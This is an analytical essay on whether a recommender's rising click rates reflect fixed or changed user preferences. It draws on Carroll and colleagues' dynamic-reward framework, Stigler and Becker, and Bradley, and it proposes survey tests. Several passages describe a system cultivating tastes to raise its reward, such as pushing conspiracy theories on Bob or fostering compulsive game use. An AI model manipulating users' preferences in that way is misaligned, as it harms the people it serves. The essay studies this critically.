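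Allcott, Gentzkow and Song return to the experiment in a 2026 policy brief, *Digital addiction*. They keep the 31% estimate but now emphasise how much people differ. They calculate that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants (the earlier paper had 26%) and more than an hour for 32%. They suggest that governments could require platforms and phone makers to offer time limits and regularly prompt people to consider them, or to set default limits that users can change. Governments could also regulate features that worsen self-control problems, but they acknowledge that it is hard to distinguish an addictive feature from one that is simply engaging.

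## Deciding whether the reward shows a changed preference

In the news-and-game example, a user's probability of clicking on the game rises from 0.4 to 0.95 as the service keeps showing it. This could happen without any change in her preferences if she has always preferred familiar games to new ones, just as a diner who likes variety wants something else after three evenings of pasta. Or the showings may have changed her preferences, so that she judges the thirtieth showing by different tastes than the first.

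### Two models of the same clicks

Let $r(h,a)$ be the expected reward of action $a$ after a history $h$ of past actions. To model a fixed preference, one puts the history into the state and keeps a single reward function, $R(h_t,a_t)=r(h_t,a_t)$. To model a changing preference, one gives the reward function a parameter that each action can change:

$$\text{reward}=R_{\theta_t}(a_t),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=g(\theta_t,a_t).$$

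Each model can be rewritten as the other. Setting $\theta_t=h_t$ and $R_\theta(a)=r(\theta,a)$ turns the fixed preference into a changing one. Conversely, the starting value of $\theta$ and the past actions determine $\theta_t$, so we can write $R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$ as a function of the history and the current action. (If $\theta$ also changes at random, we include $\theta$ in the state.) The two models then predict the same reward after every history, so no amount of click data can distinguish them, even from a randomised experiment.

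Only a changing preference lets us ask how the user, with her tastes at one time, would rate what the service showed her at another. The table makes this comparison for three showings of the game, with $\theta$ as her current liking for it.

| Taste used for the rating | First showing | Second showing | Third showing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first showing | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
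| Before the second | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| Before the third | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| After the third | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.65 |

A modeller can estimate only the diagonal entries (0.40, 0.45 and 0.50) from clicks, because the user always responds to each day's recommendations with that day's tastes. Filling in the other entries requires a further assumption, which here is that she rates every showing by her liking at the time of rating. A user with a fixed preference would value the third showing at 0.50 whenever she was asked, because she would take into account the two showings before it.

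### Whose taste counts

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the second model into a framework called the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It has the usual states $s$ and actions $a$, a set of possible values of $\theta$, a reward function $R_\theta$ for each value, and a rule that gives the probabilities of the next $s$ and $\theta$. The parameter $\theta$ stands for everything in a person that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions.

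There are then several ways to total the reward from a sequence of recommendations. We can score each recommendation by her taste at the time, $\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(a_t)$, or score them all by her initial taste, $\sum_t R_{\theta_1}(a_t)$, or by her final taste, $\sum_t R_{\theta_{T+1}}(a_t)$. The totals over 30 rounds of the example are as follows.

| Score | 30 showings of the game | 30 rounds of news |
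|---|---|---|
| Momentary reward | 25.2 | 21 |
| Initial taste | 12 | 21 |
| Final taste | 28.5 | 21 |

A service that maximises total clicks uses the first row. On the fixed reading, this may well be right. If she has always valued games she has practised, the sequence was worth 25.2 to her from the start, and the service helped her by getting her through the early showings. Even then, treating total clicks as the value of an evening is an assumption, since a user who values variety for its own sake might rank an evening of 15 games and 15 news items above both of these. If the showings changed her preferences, however, the service gave her something she would originally have rated far below news.

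The case for cultivation is even stronger when rewards are judged by her final taste than by momentary reward. Seven showings of the game raise her liking for it to 0.75, so they total 5.25 by her final taste, compared with 4.9 for news, although she clicked only 3.85 times on average. By momentary reward, the game needs at least 14 rounds to beat news.

Scoring by the initial taste never favours the game here, but it does not always protect people from unwanted influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that maximises reward as scored by his initial taste would push him into that life and keep him there. It would also ignore any later change of mind that he had good reasons for.

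Carroll and colleagues prove that such a problem can always be turned back into an ordinary Markov decision process with a single reward function. The new process includes the full history in the state, including the values of $\theta$, and gives no reward until the end, when the reward is the score of the whole sequence. But someone has to choose the score first, and the mathematics of the problem may not show which is right. In one of their examples, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which he rates at −100 beforehand and at 100 once he believes them. In another, a digital trainer can nudge Diana to exercise, which she rates at −100 while tired and at 100 once energised. In both cases, doing nothing is rated at 10 under the original preferences and −100 under the new ones. Over three rounds, the momentary total is therefore 100 for constant influence and 30 for doing nothing.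 Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, but any rule that uses only these numbers must treat the two cases alike.

A more cautious rule accepts a policy only if the user would rate it at least as high as doing nothing under every taste she could come to have. If doing nothing means showing only news, the rule excludes ever showing the game, because she initially rates it below news. If doing nothing means a blank screen worth 0, the rule allows both the game and the news but doesn't rank them. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring behaviour when tastes change and find that each either can encourage undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

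### The case for stable tastes

Some economists would reject the idea of a changing evaluator. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) propose that tastes are stable over time and similar between people. They argue that attributing a change in behaviour to a change in taste ends the investigation, whereas assuming fixed tastes makes economists look for a change in prices or incomes, broadly defined. They say that nobody can prove the thesis directly and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains.

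Their main device is to separate what people buy or do from what they ultimately enjoy. A listener enjoys "music appreciation", which she produces from her time and the skill she has built up through earlier listening. Suppose an hour of opera gives a beginner one unit of appreciation and an experienced listener two. As the listener gains experience, the time she needs for a unit falls from 60 minutes to 30, so she consumes more appreciation even though her taste for it hasn't changed. Whether she also spends more time on opera depends on how much more appreciation she consumes. If she goes from one unit a week to three, her weekly listening time rises from an hour to an hour and a half, but if she goes to only one and a half units, it falls to 45 minutes.

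With heroin, by contrast, past euphoria makes the euphoria users want harder to produce. Suppose a unit of euphoria takes one dose at first and two doses later, and a user cuts back only from 1 unit to 0.8. She now takes 1.6 doses instead of one but gets less euphoria. Stigler and Becker conclude that heroin is addictive because demand for euphoria responds so little to its cost, reversing the usual view that addiction makes people insensitive to price.

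The same approach works for the news-and-game example. The user has learned to get more fun out of the game, and she values fun as much as before.

An article in Mises Daily objects that Stigler and Becker have ruled out changes in taste by definition, by relabelling each one as a change in "consumption capital". The formal equivalence supports this objection. For any rewards that depend on past actions, one can invent a stock that explains them with constant tastes, so the claim that tastes are stable rules nothing out by itself.

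The explanation that past consumption builds up a stock while tastes stay fixed becomes testable when the same stock also has to explain something else. For example, Stigler and Becker suggest that weak responses to price indicate harmful addiction and strong responses indicate beneficial addiction. Chaloupka's estimates fit this pattern, since smokers respond weakly to price. However, smokers whose tastes had changed could respond just as weakly, so the estimates don't favour fixed tastes over changed ones.

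### New information, new beliefs or new desires

A person with fixed tastes can still change her mind about particular items as she learns about them. In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley (2009) asks how much preference change such learning can explain, and compares three models that differ in what can change.

Suppose a user thinks there is a 25% chance that a new game has challenging later levels. She would value a challenging game at 1 and a simple one at 0.2, so she values this one at 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.4. The table shows how each model could account for a higher value.

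| Model | What can change | Example | New value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Information | She learns for certain that later levels are challenging | 1.0 |
| Jeffrey conditioning | Information and prior beliefs | The first levels leave her with a vague impression that raises the chance to 75% | 0.8 |
| Generalised conditioning | Information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires | She comes to value simple games at 0.6 | 0.7 |

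The first two models keep her fundamental desires fixed, as Becker's thesis requires, and only the third lets them change. Defenders of stable tastes can often find a change in belief that would explain the same choice, but Bradley replies that positing such a change may be just as ad hoc as positing a change in taste. To separate these explanations, a researcher can tell all users what the later levels are like and then ask for their ratings. Any remaining differences are harder to attribute to beliefs about the game. This test is imperfect because the information can also change what a person wants. For example, a listener who learns that a singer was cruel to his family may stop enjoying his voice.

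Generalised conditioning describes how a change in some attitudes spreads to the rest, but it doesn't explain where the first change came from. Bradley's *The kinematics of belief and desire* (2007) argues that people change their preferences by making up their minds, through judgement, and rejects the view that preference change follows mechanically from fixed desires and information. Grüne-Yanoff's *Preference change and conservatism* argues that Bradley's approach is unrealistic and neglects an important mechanism of change.

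Dietrich and List (2011) describe another way preferences can change in *A model of non-informational preference change*. Each option has many properties, but only some of them matter to a person at a given time, and experience can change which ones do. Suppose news is more useful than the game and the game is more challenging. A user who cares only about usefulness prefers news. If playing makes her care about challenge instead, she prefers the game, although she has learned nothing new about either.

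### Four questions for users

A modeller can't tell from clicks alone whether a preference is fixed or changing, so they have to collect other evidence. The best way is to assign the showings at random and ask the same questions of people who saw the game and a group that never did.

**Does the effect fade with rest?** If a listener's enjoyment of a song returns after a week without it, temporary satiation is a simpler explanation than two changes of taste, though a changed taste can change back. One follow-up is often too few, because some effects fade slowly. In the social media experiment of Allcott and colleagues, an estimated 30% of the habit stock remained after three weeks. At that rate, less than 1% would remain after twelve weeks, so a researcher would need the later measurement to see that the effect was temporary. Even a permanent effect doesn't prove that tastes changed. Someone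 who has solved a crossword may not enjoy it again a year later, because she remembers the answers.

**Would she have chosen the sequence in advance?** Before the first showing, the service can describe how other users came to like the game and offer her a choice between 30 rounds of it and 30 rounds of news. If she picks the game, she must be taking her later enjoyment into account, because her initial liking alone would give the game 12 and the news 21. This supports using the momentary total, but it doesn't show that her preferences are fixed, since people sometimes want to change their tastes, for example by learning to like vegetables. If she picks the news, she may not want to become someone who likes the game, or she may not believe that she would. The projection bias described by Baucells and Sarin makes the second explanation plausible.

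**Does she endorse it afterwards?** Approval is weak evidence, because it comes from tastes the service helped to create. Bob would approve of having become a conspiracy theorist. People can also be wrong about what they like now. Chapman and Gneezy (2024) mention "inauthentic" acquired tastes, where people deceive themselves into believing they enjoy something. Disapproval is more informative. If a user plays more than ever but wishes she had never started, her choices conflict with her judgement, and a model that treats every click as a sign of preference won't capture that conflict.

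The answers from before and after are most useful together.

| | Approves afterwards | Disapproves afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Would have chosen it | No conflict between the two evaluations | Derek, who becomes a poet and hates it |
| Would not have chosen it | Bob and Diana | Both evaluations count against the sequence |

Only the mixed cases force the designer to decide which evaluation should count.

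**Has a listener's judgement of a song changed, or only her appetite for it?** A listener who has just heard a song ten times can still think it is excellent and not want to hear it again tonight. Researchers can ask her how good the song is and, separately, whether she would like to hear it now. They can also let her choose today what she will hear in two weeks. If she turns the song down for tonight but picks it for later, she has probably lost only her appetite for it. However, her current boredom may influence both her rating and her choice for later. Her judgement can also change because she has noticed more in the music, which Stigler and Becker would count as greater skill.

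Carroll and colleagues doubt that existing methods for learning reward functions can separate these components. Such methods infer a single function from a person's behaviour or ratings, so the function mixes her preferences with her moods, beliefs and biases. Carroll and colleagues leave open what should count as a change in reward, but they consider it reasonable not to count satiation. A person who doesn't want breakfast right after eating it hasn't necessarily changed her tastes.

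### A song, an opera and a habit

The table gives plausible answers for three familiar cases. They are illustrations, and a real user could answer differently.

| Question | Boredom with a song | Acquired taste for opera | Compulsive checking of an app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the effect fade with rest? | Yes, within days or weeks | Only slightly | Yes, but slowly |
| Would she have chosen it in advance? | Yes, with fewer repeats | Perhaps not | No |
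| Does she endorse it afterwards? | Mostly | Yes | No |
| What has changed? | Appetite | Judgement and appetite | Appetite |

One evaluator and a history-dependent reward are enough to model boredom with a song. Suppose a listener's enjoyment of five plays in a row is 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and would be 0.3 for a sixth. Adding up her enjoyment at the time of each play gives a momentary total of 3.0. Scoring every play by her final taste (0.3) gives 1.5, which lowers the value of even the first play because she later tired of the song. Scoring every play by her initial taste (0.8) gives 4.0, which ignores the boredom. If her enjoyment is back to 0.8 a month later, the momentary total is the sensible one to use.

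Opera is harder, because the answers fit both a new skill and a new taste. As a further test, listeners could try to tell skilled performances from mediocre ones, without knowing who is singing, before and after a season of opera. If enjoyment rises only among those whose ear improves, that supports Stigler and Becker's explanation. If it rises just as much among the others, exposure has probably changed their liking more directly. The test isn't conclusive, since people who start to like opera may listen more carefully and so improve.

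Continued use after an incentive ends is also ambiguous. Chapman and Gneezy describe parents who reward a child for reading the first three chapters of a book, hoping the child will want to know what happens next. A child who finishes the book may have acquired a taste for reading or may only have wanted to know the ending. Offering a different book later would help distinguish these explanations.

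If the designer still can't tell whether listeners have gained a skill or a taste, she can compare the plans under all three totals. A plan that comes out best under all three is a safe choice on either reading. When the totals disagree, as they do for the game, she has to decide whether the service may cultivate a taste that the user didn't ask for. One way to avoid deciding this for users is to ask them in advance.

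If the user has a compulsive habit, it is a mistake to treat her clicks as her evaluation. Suppose her probability of clicking on the game rises from 0.4 to 0.95 as before, but at every stage she says that a showing is worth 0.4 to her and that news is worth 0.7. The click total for 30 showings is still 25.2. By her own judgement, the showings were worth 12 and the news would have been worth 21. These figures match those for the initial taste, but here her judgement never changed. She might understate how much she enjoys the game because she is embarrassed, so it is useful to check what she says against a choice with consequences, such as whether to set a time limit that she can't lift until the next day.
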